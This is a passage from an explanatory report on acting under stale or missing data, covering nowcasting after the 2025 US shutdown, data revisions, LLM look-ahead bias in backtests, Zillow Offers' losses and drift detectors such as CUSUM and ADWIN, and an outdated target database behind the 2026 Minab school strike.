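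A new release changes the nowcast only if it differs from the model's forecast. If retail sales rise by more than forecast, for example, the model raises its estimate of the factors, which raises the nowcast.

The size of the adjustment comes from the Kalman filter, named after the engineer Rudolf Kalman. For a single quantity, the update is

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (published figure − forecast of that figure)

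The gain is *P* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the variance of the old estimate's error and *R* is the variance of the published figure's error. The gain therefore ranges from close to 1 for a precise release to close to 0 for a very noisy one.

Suppose a forecaster believes that US employment is growing by 20,000 jobs a month, with a standard deviation of 40,000. BLS then reports a gain of 64,000 for November. BLS says a monthly change has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, which at its usual 90% confidence level implies a standard error of about 74,000. The forecaster therefore gives the new figure a weight of 40² / (40² + 74²), or 0.23. The figure is 44,000 above the forecaster's estimate, so the estimate rises by about 10,000, to 30,000. Its standard deviation falls only from 40,000 to 35,000, because one month's figure contains little information.

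When a release is missing, this simple version of the filter keeps its estimate at 20,000, but its uncertainty grows. If the true growth rate drifts with a standard deviation of 15,000 a month, two months without data raise the forecaster's standard deviation from 40,000 to 45,000. The gain on the next release is then 0.27 instead of 0.23. So after a gap, an agent should rely less on its old estimate and respond more strongly to the first new figure.

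That holds only if the new figure is as reliable as usual. Powell warned on December 10 that the coming data might be distorted as well as volatile, and that the committee would read it with "a somewhat skeptical eye". If the shutdown had doubled the standard error of the job count, the gain would have fallen to 0.09, and the same surprise would have raised the estimate by only about 4,000 jobs.

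During the shutdown, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published an estimate of the unemployment rate that combined private and official data. It put the October rate at about 4.4%. There will be no official October rate to compare it with.

### GDPNow and the gold imports

The best-known US nowcast is GDPNow, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta has published since 2014. It forecasts 13 components of gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, and combines them much as the government's statisticians do, with no adjustments by judgement. The bank reports that its final nowcast for each quarter has differed from the government's first estimate of annualized growth by an average of about 0.8 percentage points. That is accurate enough to distinguish a boom from a slump, but not growth of 1.5% from 2%.

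GDPNow did much worse in early 2025. Traders were shipping large amounts of gold to the United States, partly because they feared new tariffs. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports from total spending. They leave gold bought as an investment out of those imports because the spending total doesn't include it. GDPNow's trade data did include the gold, so the model wrongly subtracted billions of dollars. On February 28, its nowcast for the first quarter fell from growth of 2.3% to a contraction of 1.5%.

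The Atlanta Fed then published a second version that adjusted for gold. On the eve of the official release, the standard version showed a contraction of 2.7% and the adjusted one showed 1.5%. The government's first estimate was a contraction of 0.3%, so gold accounted for about half of the error. Much of the rest probably came from other goods that firms had imported early to avoid tariffs. These goods should have appeared in inventories as well as imports, but the inventory data arrived later.

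All the data GDPNow used was fresh. It failed because a relationship between imports and output that had held well enough until then stopped holding. The failure also shows why somebody should check which release moved a nowcast before acting on it. A sudden fall of nearly four points caused by a single trade report is a reason to examine that report.

### Old prices with a new date

The official figures released in December also contained stale data. To calculate November's price changes, BLS needed October prices, which it had never collected, so its software used the last price it had for each item. For most goods and services that price was from September, but for rents it was from April, because BLS surveys each group of rented homes only once every six months.

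Suppose all rents rise by 0.3% a month. BLS normally takes the sixth root of a group's six-month change, which gives the right monthly figure. For October it recorded no change, so the rent index stayed about 0.3% too low until April 2026, when BLS surveyed the same homes again. Their rents had then been rising for twelve months since the last real reading, and the sixth root of that change is about 0.6%, which corrected the index.

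Rent and its equivalent for homeowners make up about a third of the index, so in this example overall inflation looked about 0.1 points too low for several months. The published annual rate fell from 3.0% in September to 2.7% in November. Someone who took the November figure at face value would have overestimated the progress on inflation.

BLS acknowledges that carrying old prices forward understates inflation when prices are rising. It says it did so anyway because an untested estimate chosen at the last minute might have looked like manipulation, and because its software and published rules already specified this method. Those are good reasons for a statistical agency, whose figures are useful only if people trust them. But the method leaves users to make the correction themselves, and they have to know that it is needed. The gap will also affect the index in 2027, because that year's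 weights depend on spending surveys that missed October and November.

### First estimates and later ones

BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2025), published in December, six days after the second cut, put unemployment at 4.6% in November, up from 4.4% in September, which seemed to support the cut. However, the underlying counts of workers give rates of 4.56% and 4.44%, a rise of only about 0.12 points that rounding made look like 0.2. BLS needed a change of 0.26 points to call it statistically significant, partly because the share of households that responded had fallen to a record low of 64%.

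The monthly job counts then changed repeatedly. The last column is from BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026).

| Change in jobs | Known on December 10 | Published December 16 | Published January 9 | Published February 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | −4,000 | −26,000 | −26,000 | −70,000 |
| September | +119,000 | +108,000 | +108,000 | +76,000 |
| October | No figure | −105,000 | −173,000 | −140,000 |
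| November | No figure | +64,000 | +56,000 | +41,000 |

Most of October's drop came from federal employees who had accepted a resignation offer earlier in the year and left the payroll that month. An agent that read only the total would have mistaken a known, one-off event for a sudden slump.

In February BLS also cut its estimate of job growth for the whole of 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Each year it corrects its survey against nearly complete tax records, and this time the correction lowered the estimated number of jobs in March 2025 by 898,000. That is about 75,000 for each month since the previous correction, so Powell's adjustment of 60,000 was reasonable. For the months he was discussing, May to September, the revisions lowered average growth from 39,000 to 13,000 a month, still above zero. BLS had not yet checked those months against the tax records, so the average could change again.

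Waller, a member of the committee, had argued for months that surveys and business contacts were a better guide than the official counts. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve, he said that BLS had cut its figure for average monthly job growth in the second quarter of 2025 from 150,000 to 64,000. The February revisions lowered it further, to 34,000. These revisions support his view of that quarter, but ADP's error in November is a reason not to prefer private data in general.

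GDP revisions can be larger. On January 30, 2009, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US GDP, estimated that output had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. Four weeks later it changed the figure to 6.2%, and in 2011 to 8.9%. More recent estimates are around 8.5%. Congress passed its main stimulus package in February 2009, between the first two estimates, when the published rate of decline for the worst quarter of the recession was less than half the more recent figure.

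The first estimate was unreliable because BEA published it before some of the data for December 2008 existed and had to fill the gaps with assumptions. Such assumptions tend to work when the economy is steady but fail when it is changing fast, which is when a government most needs the figure.

### Judging decisions by what was known

Athanasios Orphanides (2001), then an economist at the Federal Reserve, examined what revisions do to a rule for setting interest rates in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*. The rule, proposed by the economist John Taylor in 1993, is

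interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

where the output gap is how far output is above or below what the economy can sustain, in percent. If inflation is 3% and output seems to be 3% below that level, the rule gives a rate of 4%. If later data shows that output was only 1% below it, the rule should have given 5%. The difference equals four ordinary quarter-point moves.

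Taylor had shown that his rule described the Federal Reserve's decisions from 1987 to 1992 well. Orphanides recovered the figures and forecasts that Fed staff had at the time and applied the rule to them. Its recommendations differed considerably from those based on revised data and matched the Fed's decisions less closely. In later work, Orphanides argued that policymakers in the 1970s had kept interest rates too low partly because their data greatly exaggerated how far output was below its sustainable level.

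His finding also affects how to test an agent. If a wholesaler tests a purchasing rule on last year's corrected stock records, the rule will look better than it would have performed, because nobody had the corrections when they placed the orders. A fair test needs a copy of the records as they stood each day.

### Language models that remember the outcome

Language models can turn text into new numerical indicators for nowcasts. *Enhancing GDP nowcasts with ChatGPT* (De Bondt and Sun, 2025), a European Central Bank paper, used ChatGPT to score what press releases about surveys of purchasing managers implied about current economic activity. The scores improved nowcasts of euro area GDP. The same approach could turn the Beige Book into a series of numbers that a model can use to update its estimates.

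Such a method is hard to test on past periods. A model asked in 2025 to nowcast the end of 2008 was trained on text about the recession, so it may recall the answer instead of estimating it. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that a model could recall many economic figures from before its knowledge cutoff, and that telling it to use only information available at an earlier date did not reliably prevent this.

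*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, found that the models it tested often blended the first published value of a statistic with its later revisions. The models could usually recall when a single report had come out, but across many reports, a model asked to respond as if on a given day was likely to treat some unpublished figures as already available. Even a model following instructions to forecast from a past date can therefore use later information.

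The safest test uses only figures published after the model's cutoff. For a model with a January 2026 cutoff, only about ten new monthly jobs reports would be available by December, too few to distinguish a good nowcaster from a lucky one. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) instead trained a series of models, each on text from before a given date. Researchers can test these on many past years, but the models are much smaller than the commercial ones a firm would use.

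The shutdown also created a simple test of whether an agent recognises missing data. If asked for the US unemployment rate in October 2025, the agent should answer that no official rate exists. Its software could easily hide this gap. BLS marks it with a dash, which has no footnote in the plain text files. A program that skips the dash or replaces it with September's rate gives the agent a figure that looks real.

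### Acting, waiting or taking a smaller step

When no fresh reading exists, an agent can act on the data it has, wait, act on a nowcast, or take a smaller step that it can reverse. Powell's comparison to driving in fog supported waiting or taking the smaller step. Waller objected that fog may be a reason to slow down but "doesn't tell you to pull over to the side of the road", according to Fox Business' *Fed Reserve chair candidate Chris Waller smacks down Powell's 'driving in the fog' claim*. In November he said that the September jobs report and other data due in the next few weeks were unlikely to change his mind, according to Kitco's *Fed's Waller says weak job market justifies rate cut in December* (2025). Waiting for the data therefore had little value for him, but more for committee members who found the December decision finely balanced.

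Axios' *Government data blackout is fueling the Fed's rate cut rift* (2025) questions whether missing data should change policy at all. A little algebra supports the doubt. Let *a* be the setting an agent chooses and *x* the best setting, which it doesn't know, and let the loss be (*a* − *x*)². The expected loss is then

(*a* − average of *x*)² + variance of *x*

Missing data increases the variance, but the agent's choice doesn't affect that term. The best choice is still the average of *x*, however much data is missing. If the available evidence supports a cut of half a point, the agent should make that cut.

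Drivers slow down in fog because a crash is irreversible and because they will soon see further ahead. Without those two conditions, caution needs another reason, such as uncertainty about what the action will do. William Brainard analysed this uncertainty in 1967, and it justifies smaller steps even when the data is perfect. Suppose an agent wants to change an outcome by *g*, and each unit of action changes it by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of *s*. If the agent takes *a* units of action, the expected squared error is (*g* − *a*)² + *s*²*a*², which is smallest when *a* = *g* / (1 + *s*²). If *s* is 0.5, the agent should do 80% of what it would do if it were sure of the effect.

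The Federal Reserve's situation only partly met the conditions for waiting. It could reverse a quarter-point cut at the next meeting, although several members feared that the cut might make people doubt its commitment to 2% inflation. Better data was due in six days, but the next scheduled meeting was seven weeks away, and the committee rarely changes rates between meetings. Without the cut, a firm with a $1 million loan tied to the Federal Reserve's rate would have paid about $336 more in interest over those seven weeks.

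The larger drawback of waiting was the risk that, with employers hiring so little, a wave of layoffs could raise unemployment quickly. Most members thought a cut would help prevent a major deterioration. Later figures showed unemployment at 4.4% in December and 4.3% in January, so no such deterioration had happened. These figures don't prove that waiting would have been safe, because the risk could have been real even though the layoffs didn't come. They also don't show that the cut worked, because a change in interest rates takes much longer than a few weeks to affect hiring.

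The wholesaler's agent can compare its options in dollars. Suppose a fault takes the stock database offline for two days, and there is a 20% chance that a colleague has already ordered the forty pumps. Each pump costs $125, and any more will be worthless if the colleague has ordered them. Otherwise, each earns a profit of $100, but the customers for ten of them will go elsewhere if the agent waits. A second delivery costs $150.

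| Choice | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| Order forty now | $2,200 |
| Wait two days, then order thirty if nobody else has ordered | $2,400 |
| Order ten now, then thirty more if nobody else has ordered | $2,830 |
| Estimate whether a colleague has ordered, then order forty or wait | $3,020 |

The last row assumes an estimate that is right 90% of the time, perhaps from the supplier's recent emails, and leaves out the cost of making it. If the estimate were right only 80% of the time, its advantage over the smaller order would shrink to about $10. So the smaller order is a good choice when the agent can't reliably estimate what is missing, or doesn't know how reliable its estimate is.

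Some commitments are no safer when made smaller, such as deleting half of a database instead of all of it. But an agent that can't find out whether anyone still uses a database can disconnect it for a week before deleting it, and reconnect it if somebody complains.

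## A market that changed: Zillow Offers and drift detection

In 2021 the US property website Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars on homes it had bought to resell. Unlike the Federal Reserve in autumn 2025, it had plenty of recent data. Its database covered more than 135 million homes, according to its 2021 annual report (*Form 10-K*). But prices had begun to move differently, so accurate facts about a home no longer led to an accurate forecast of its resale price.

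### How Zillow priced a home

Zillow has published automatic valuations, called Zestimates, since 2006. Claims Journal (2021) reports that their median error was more than 14% at first. By the end of 2021, it was 2.65% for homes on the market, where the asking price is a strong clue, and 7.26% for other homes.

In 2018 Zillow started Zillow Offers, which bought homes for cash, renovated them and resold them. On an earnings call in November 2021, Zillow (2021) told investors that the business had depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead, so an estimate of current value wasn't enough. Its target was to keep the average result within two percentage points of breaking even.

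Suppose a home is worth $400,000 today and the model expects prices to rise by 6% before the resale, to $424,000. If repairs, holding costs and selling costs come to $24,000, the company can offer $400,000 and break even. If prices then rise by only 2%, the home sells for $408,000 and the company loses $16,000. Every recorded fact about the home was correct, but the forecast relied on a growth rate that had ended.

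### From profit to write-down

In early 2021 prices rose faster than Zillow's models forecast, so its homes sold for more than expected. After a good first quarter, the company decided to buy faster. Its average profit in the second quarter was 5.76%, nearly three times the top of the target range. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

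Prices were still rising in the second half of the year, but finance chief Allen Parker said on the call that growth had slowed significantly. In its third-quarter results, Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter. The table uses quarterly figures from the annual report.

| 2021 | Revenue from homes | Direct costs, including write-downs | Difference |
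|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $704 million | $645 million | +$60 million |
| Second quarter | $777 million | $708 million | +$70 million |
| Third quarter | $1,186 million | $1,423 million | −$237 million |
| Fourth quarter | $3,348 million | $3,332 million | +$16 million |

After selling costs, interest, staff and other expenses, the homes business lost $881 million before tax in 2021.

On October 18 Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy homes for the rest of the year, blaming a backlog of renovations. On November 2 it announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its more than 6,400 jobs. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had agreed to buy but did not yet own. Zillow had committed to those homes when it signed the contracts, so the October pause came too late to avoid those losses.

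Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors, "Our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible" (Inman, 2021). Barton believed Zillow could solve its forecasting problems in most markets. But the business had to be much larger to make steady profits, and at that size a similar error could put the whole company at risk.

Zillow's forecast of its losses was probably wrong too. Full-year write-downs were $407.9 million, which leaves only about $104 million for the fourth quarter. Some losses may have appeared elsewhere in the accounts, but fourth-quarter revenue slightly exceeded direct costs, so the homes seem to have sold for more than Zillow expected.

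The second-quarter profit was itself a sign of trouble. At 5.76%, it was well outside the plus or minus 2% that the business plan allowed, which showed that the forecasts were too far off. Because the error made money, it was easy to mistake for success. An agent that checks its forecasts only after a loss can miss a problem like this while the errors are still profitable.

### Competing explanations

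Barton blames the forecasts. Some outside evidence supports this, but not all of it is strong. BloombergQuint reports that KeyBanc analysts found two thirds of the Zillow listings they checked were priced below what the company had paid, by 4.5% on average. Fortune (2021) describes a Bank of America study of more than 300 homes, which found that Zillow's prices in Austin implied growth of 27% a year since each home's previous sale, compared with a five-year average of 6% for the city. That comparison probably exaggerates the overpayment, because prices had risen unusually fast during the pandemic.

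Managers may also have overridden the models. A 2024 court order, reprinted in Zillow's *Appendix* (2026) to its Supreme Court petition, summarises allegations by investors who sued the company. They say that Project Ketchup, a programme to catch up with competitors, let purchasing managers raise the model's offers by up to 7%. On August 5, 2021, Zillow told investors that it had doubled its purchases in a single quarter because of better models, but did not mention these increases. Zillow's *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026) maintains that the models did improve, though not by enough, and describes the changes as adjustments for volatile price growth.

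Both accounts could be true. A manual increase corrected a real error if the models lagged behind prices in the spring, but it became an overpayment if managers left it in place once growth slowed. A 7% increase on a home at Zillow's average resale price for 2021, $387,600, is about $27,000, close to the write-down per home. But 7% was the alleged maximum, so manual increases are unlikely to explain the whole loss.

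The push for volume also made errors more expensive. The investors allege that Zillow cut contractors' rates, that many contractors then took less of its work, and that unfinished homes piled up. Inman (2021) reports that the company told staff each home cost $225 a day to hold. An extra sixty days would therefore cost $13,500, or about 3.5% of the average resale price, and leave the home exposed to the market for longer. One accountant said managers showed little concern as losses mounted, partly because the plan accepted early losses in return for market share.

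A fourth explanation is adverse selection. Mind Matters (2021) points out that an informed seller will take an offer that is too high and go to an agent if it is too low. Suppose a model's errors are equally often −6%, −2%, +2% and +6%, and sellers accept only the offers above the true value. The model is right on average, but the company overpays by an average of 4% on the homes it buys. Only about 10% of serious sellers accepted Zillow's offers, which leaves plenty of room for this effect. However, it doesn't explain the timing, because sellers were just as free to choose in the profitable second quarter.

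The market alone can't explain the losses either, because Opendoor, Zillow's chief competitor, was still selling homes in Phoenix for more than it had paid. The most plausible account is that growth slowed after Zillow had raised its offers to match a faster market, and that its rush to expand made the losses larger. No court has settled the matter. In October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to end the investors' case, but the deal still needs court approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*).

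### Concept drift and changes in the inputs

Let *x* be everything a model receives about a home, including recent prices nearby, and let *y* be the resale price. The probability of seeing a particular pair is

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*)

where P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of a resale price given those facts. In these terms, concept drift is a change in P(*y* | *x*). If only P(*x*) changes, the model receives different inputs but the relationship it learned still holds. Some researchers call the first "real drift" and the second "virtual drift".

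If Zillow had started buying more large homes, and large homes kept selling for the same prices as before, only the inputs would have changed. The model might have become less accurate if its training data included few large homes, but the relationship it had learned between inputs and sale price would not have been out of date. That relationship changes when identical homes with identical recent price growth begin to sell for less than they used to.

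*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) explains that inputs alone can reveal virtual drift, or a mixture of the two kinds, but not a change confined to P(*y* | *x*). To detect that change, an agent has to wait for results and compare them with its forecasts.

### Adding up small errors: CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, in 1954 for quality control in factories. It adds up errors that are each too small to cause concern. After each new error *e*, it calculates

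new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + *e* − *k*)

and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* is the amount of error the method ignores each time. Resetting a negative sum to zero prevents a long run of good results from hiding a later run of bad ones.

Suppose a company resells homes every week and records the average shortfall from its forecasts, in percentage points. A positive number means the homes sold for less than forecast. In this invented series, *k* is 1 and the forecasts are about two points too high from week 5 onward.

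| Week | Shortfall | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 + 1.0 − 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 0 − 2.0 − 1, reset | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0 + 2.5 − 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 1.5 − 1.0 − 1, reset | 0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0 + 3.0 − 1 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 2.0 + 1.0 − 1 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 2.0 + 4.0 − 1 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 5.0 + 2.5 − 1 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 6.5 + 3.0 − 1 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 8.5 + 2.5 − 1 | 10.0 |

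The shortfall in week 8 is the same size as the harmless one in week 3, but it follows three other positive errors. The alarm comes in week 8 with a threshold of 6, in week 9 with a threshold of 8, and in week 10 with a threshold of 10.

Zillow would have needed a second CUSUM, run on the same errors with their signs reversed, to detect that homes were selling for more than forecast in the spring of 2021.

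### Quick alarms and false ones

A lower threshold gives faster warnings but more false alarms. The next table assumes that weekly errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of two points. It uses a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, with *k* still at 1.

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a two-point shift |
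|---|---|---|
| 6 | 119 weeks | 6.4 weeks |
| 8 | 338 weeks | 8.3 weeks |
| 10 | 938 weeks | 10.3 weeks |

Raising the threshold from 6 to 10 makes false alarms nearly eight times rarer and adds four weeks to detection. In the third quarter Zillow bought about 745 homes a week. If it overpaid by 2% on each, the excess would total about $5.8 million a week, or $23 million over those four weeks.

The lowest threshold is less attractive when a company uses it in many places. If the company ran a separate CUSUM for each of 25 cities, it would get a false alarm about every five weeks, and managers might learn to ignore the alarms. With the highest threshold, it would get one about every nine months. Housing errors also tend to persist from one week to the next, so false alarms would be more frequent in practice than in the table.

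### Two detectors from machine learning

The Drift Detection Method, which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, counts mistakes instead of measuring their size. A company could count a sale as a mistake if the home sells for at least 5% less than forecast. After *n* sales, the method calculates the share of mistakes, *p*, and its standard error:

*s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

It stores the values of *p* and *s* from the point where *p* + *s* was lowest. It gives a warning when the current *p* + *s* reaches the stored *p* plus twice the stored *s*, and signals drift at the stored *p* plus three times the stored *s*. The system can save the examples that arrive after the warning and use them to train a new model.

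Suppose 10 of the first 100 sales are mistakes. Then *p* is 0.10 and *s* is 0.03, so the warning level is 0.16 and the drift level is 0.19. If 6 of the next 15 sales are mistakes, *p* + *s* rises to 0.171, which triggers a warning. If 10 of the 25 sales after the first 100 are mistakes, the sum reaches 0.193 and the method declares drift.

Because *p* covers every sale since the last reset, a long successful history dilutes new mistakes. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà addressed this in 2007 with ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and tries dividing it at different points into an older part with *n*₀ results and a newer part with *n*₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

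√(ln(4*n* / *δ*) / (2*m*)), where *n* = *n*₀ + *n*₁ and *m* = 1 / (1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁),

it discards older results. The results must lie between 0 and 1, and *δ* limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. The window grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change.

The table shows how many new sales each method needs when the share of mistakes jumps from exactly 10% to exactly 40%, with *δ* at 0.05.

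| Sales before the change | Drift Detection Method | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 119 |
| 1,000 | 66 | 68 |
| 10,000 | 203 | 77 |

The older method is faster for a new business and slower for an established one. ADWIN needs a reasonable amount of history before it can be confident that the two parts differ, but further history barely slows it down. Another version of ADWIN uses the variance of the results and usually reacts sooner.

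### When outcomes arrive months later

All three detectors start counting when a result arrives. The company learns the resale price of a home it buys today only after renovating and selling it, and by then it may have bought thousands more.

The length of the delay depends on what has gone wrong. Suppose every home takes 20 weeks to resell. If managers start offering 2% too much, the CUSUM can't begin to rise until the first affected home sells, 20 weeks later. A slowdown in the market appears sooner because it also affects homes the company already owns. If weekly price growth falls by a quarter of a point, homes sold four weeks later are one point short of their forecasts, and homes sold eight weeks later are two points short.

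The table leaves out random errors and assumes that the company keeps buying 745 homes a week.

| What changes | Threshold | Weeks until the alarm | Homes bought by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers rise by two points | 6 | 26 | 19,400 |
| Offers rise by two points | 10 | 30 | 22,400 |
| Market growth slows | 6 | 11 | 8,200 |
| Market growth slows | 10 | 13 | 9,700 |

When offers are too high, changing the threshold saves at most four weeks, while waiting for resales takes twenty. A company in this position would gain more from observing outcomes sooner than from a better detector.

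Recent work on drift pays more attention to this problem. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) notes that the usual methods assume outcomes arrive on time, and argues that the important quantity is the length of the delay relative to the time between changes. If a market changes every two years and results take four months, the results describe the old market for about a sixth of the time. If it changes every six months, the share rises to two thirds. *DT-GOL* (2026) calls this period the "blind adaptation zone". It warns that when delays are long, detectors miss the change and models that update continuously lack the results they need to learn from.

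Late results can also be unrepresentative. In tests on eleven datasets, Parreira and Prati found that measured accuracy fell as delays grew (*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, 2026). A delay makes an estimate late, and also biases it if the delay is related to the model or the outcome. Home sales have this bias because bargains sell quickly and overpriced homes stay on the market, so the first resales after a change will tend to look better than the rest.

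### Signals that arrive sooner

Some useful signals appear before a home sells. KeyBanc's analysts compared asking prices with purchase prices and found likely losses while Zillow still owned the homes. A company can make the same comparison every day for its own listings, and can also track price cuts and days without an offer. These signals are imperfect, since a company in a hurry to sell may cut prices even if its forecasts were accurate. But a rough estimate after three weeks can be more useful than an exact result after twenty.

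Zillow already made one such check for its accounts. At the end of each quarter, it compared what its homes had cost with its latest estimate of what they would sell for, and this comparison led to the $304 million write-down. Making the comparison every week could have revealed the problem earlier, unless the new estimates had the same error as the original forecasts.

Zillow could also learn from the homes of sellers who refused its offers. About 90% of serious sellers refused, and many presumably sold through an agent soon afterwards. Zillow would not have to renovate those homes or risk its own money to see the sale prices. These sales are biased in the opposite direction from its own purchases, because sellers refuse offers that are too low, so the company would need to compare both groups.

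Monitoring the inputs is faster still, and it helps find unfamiliar homes. Court Cunningham, chief executive of the home-buying company Orchard, told The Real Deal (2021) that a pricing system has "to know when it's confident and when it's not". A system can pass a home to a human appraiser when there are few similar sales. But this check would not have revealed that prices were rising more slowly for the kind of ordinary homes Zillow had bought all year.

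### Limiting what is at risk

A spending limit works before any result arrives. The most useful limit is on the number of homes bought or under contract but not yet resold, since those are the ones an undetected error can affect. If *B* is the largest loss the company can accept, *P* the average price and *q* the largest plausible error, the limit is

*B* / (*P* × *q*)

If *B* is $50 million and the average price is $387,600, the company can hold about 6,450 homes with a plausible error of 2%, or 2,150 with a plausible error of 6%. According to the 2024 court order, Zillow admitted overpaying for nearly 18,000 homes. At the same average price, a 6% error on that many homes would cost about $420 million.

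The limit can tighten as evidence of drift builds. Suppose *q* rises steadily from 2% when the CUSUM is zero to 6% when the CUSUM reaches a threshold of 6. In the worked series, the limit falls to about 3,900 homes in week 5 and 2,400 in week 7, a week before the alarm. If the errors turn out to be chance, the CUSUM falls and the limit rises again, so a false alarm causes some lost business instead of a complete halt.

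Such a limit also responds to a backlog. A company that buys three times as many homes as it sells, as Zillow did in the third quarter, reaches the limit quickly and has to stop buying, even if every forecast still looks accurate. But the limit also prevents profitable purchases when the forecasts are right. That is a serious drawback for a business that needs volume to make money, and it may be why Zillow chose to close the business instead of running a smaller one.

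Another option is to buy a small number of homes as a test. If resale errors on individual homes have a standard deviation of 8%, the average error across 100 purchases in a city has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect an overpayment of two points. The test would cost about $775,000 if offers really are two points too high. The measured overpayment would include any effect of adverse selection.

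Test purchases are much less useful for predicting the market. The results from a hundred homes take as long to arrive as any others, and a slowdown affects all the homes together, so buying more of them adds little information about it. A company that buys a hundred homes in April, sells them at a profit in August and then buys ten thousand is relying on the market staying the same until winter. Test purchases therefore work best alongside a limit that stays in force after the test succeeds.

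The wholesaler's purchasing agent could follow a similar plan. Its software might allow up to sixty unsold pumps while sales match forecasts, but only twenty once sales start to fall short. It could also count builders' requests for quotes, which would probably drop weeks before sales do.

### Whether language-model agents notice

Language models can detect a large change in the figures they are given. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a stock-control test in which demand jumped from about 100 units to 273 in period 16 and 170 in period 17. The model first flagged a possible outlier or new season, and a period later classified the change as a shift in demand. That reasoning is sensible, but almost any detector would have caught a jump of that size.

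The same model also wrote of a changed "regime" when average demand fell from 116 over three periods to 79 over the next three, a drop that could easily be chance with so few observations. A few well-chosen examples show that a model can describe a change, but measuring its reliability also requires counting false alarms.

Two market simulations have encouraging results, though neither required the agents to infer from delayed outcomes that their forecasts had failed. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026), households trade electricity with each other. When the researchers raised both the retail price and the price paid for surplus power by seven cents per kilowatt-hour, a simple learning rule did much worse, while the language-model agents did about as well as before. But the agents saw the new prices, whereas the learning rule had to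 rediscover good bids by trial and error, so the test shows the value of having current prices more than an ability to detect drift.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), researchers changed the true value of a simulated asset. Prices followed that value more closely as agents built on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Random traders are an easy baseline to beat, and the agents saw an updated market state at every step.

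Some designers leave detection to other software. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) points out that the models in a trading team don't learn while they work, so the system around them has to adapt. Its system uses a separate program to score the state of the market, then adjusts the weight given to each agent's advice. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026), a survey, adds that such a signal makes poor results easier to interpret, because the market may have changed even if an agent's skill hasn't.

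A test closer to Zillow's problem would change the market without telling the agent and report the result of each purchase only after a long delay. It would include periods when errors make money and periods when they lose it. It would score the agent on how much it commits between the change and its decision to slow down, and penalize it for slowing down when nothing has changed.

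## An outdated target database: the Minab school strike of 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, and a US intelligence database reportedly still listed it as part of that base. The record was about ten years out of date, whereas Zillow had accurate records of its homes but made wrong forecasts of their prices.

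Most of this account rests on unnamed officials and other sources who spoke to journalists. According to Michigan Public, a US official said in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from the same month, describes three missiles striking the compound in quick succession during morning lessons, when between 170 and 264 pupils were there. After the first missile hit, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents, but the second missile hit that room.

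Counts of the dead differ. CNN's Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media's figure of 168 children and 14 adults. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths in March, while Michigan Public and Just Security both gave at least 165. A United Nations fact-finding mission put the toll at at least 156, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 for children alone.

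### An old label and a missing note

The site changed between 2013 and 2016. According to Just Security, a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down, and the building gained three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The school also had a website and was active on social media, according to Air Force Times.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US military with target data, kept the old label. Officers at Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, reportedly prepared the strike from that data without checking it against current images. The New York Times (2026) offers a partial explanation. Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the DIA, which focused on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. The war made the navy a leading target, so the military depended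 on records that had probably received little attention.

The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that a US intelligence analyst flagged the change in 2019, but the note went unseen because the military's systems did not share information. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said a separate surveillance tool picked up the change, but the finding never reached the target database. The two reports may describe the same record. Either way, rereading the database would not have helped the officers, who needed the analyst's note or a new satellite image.

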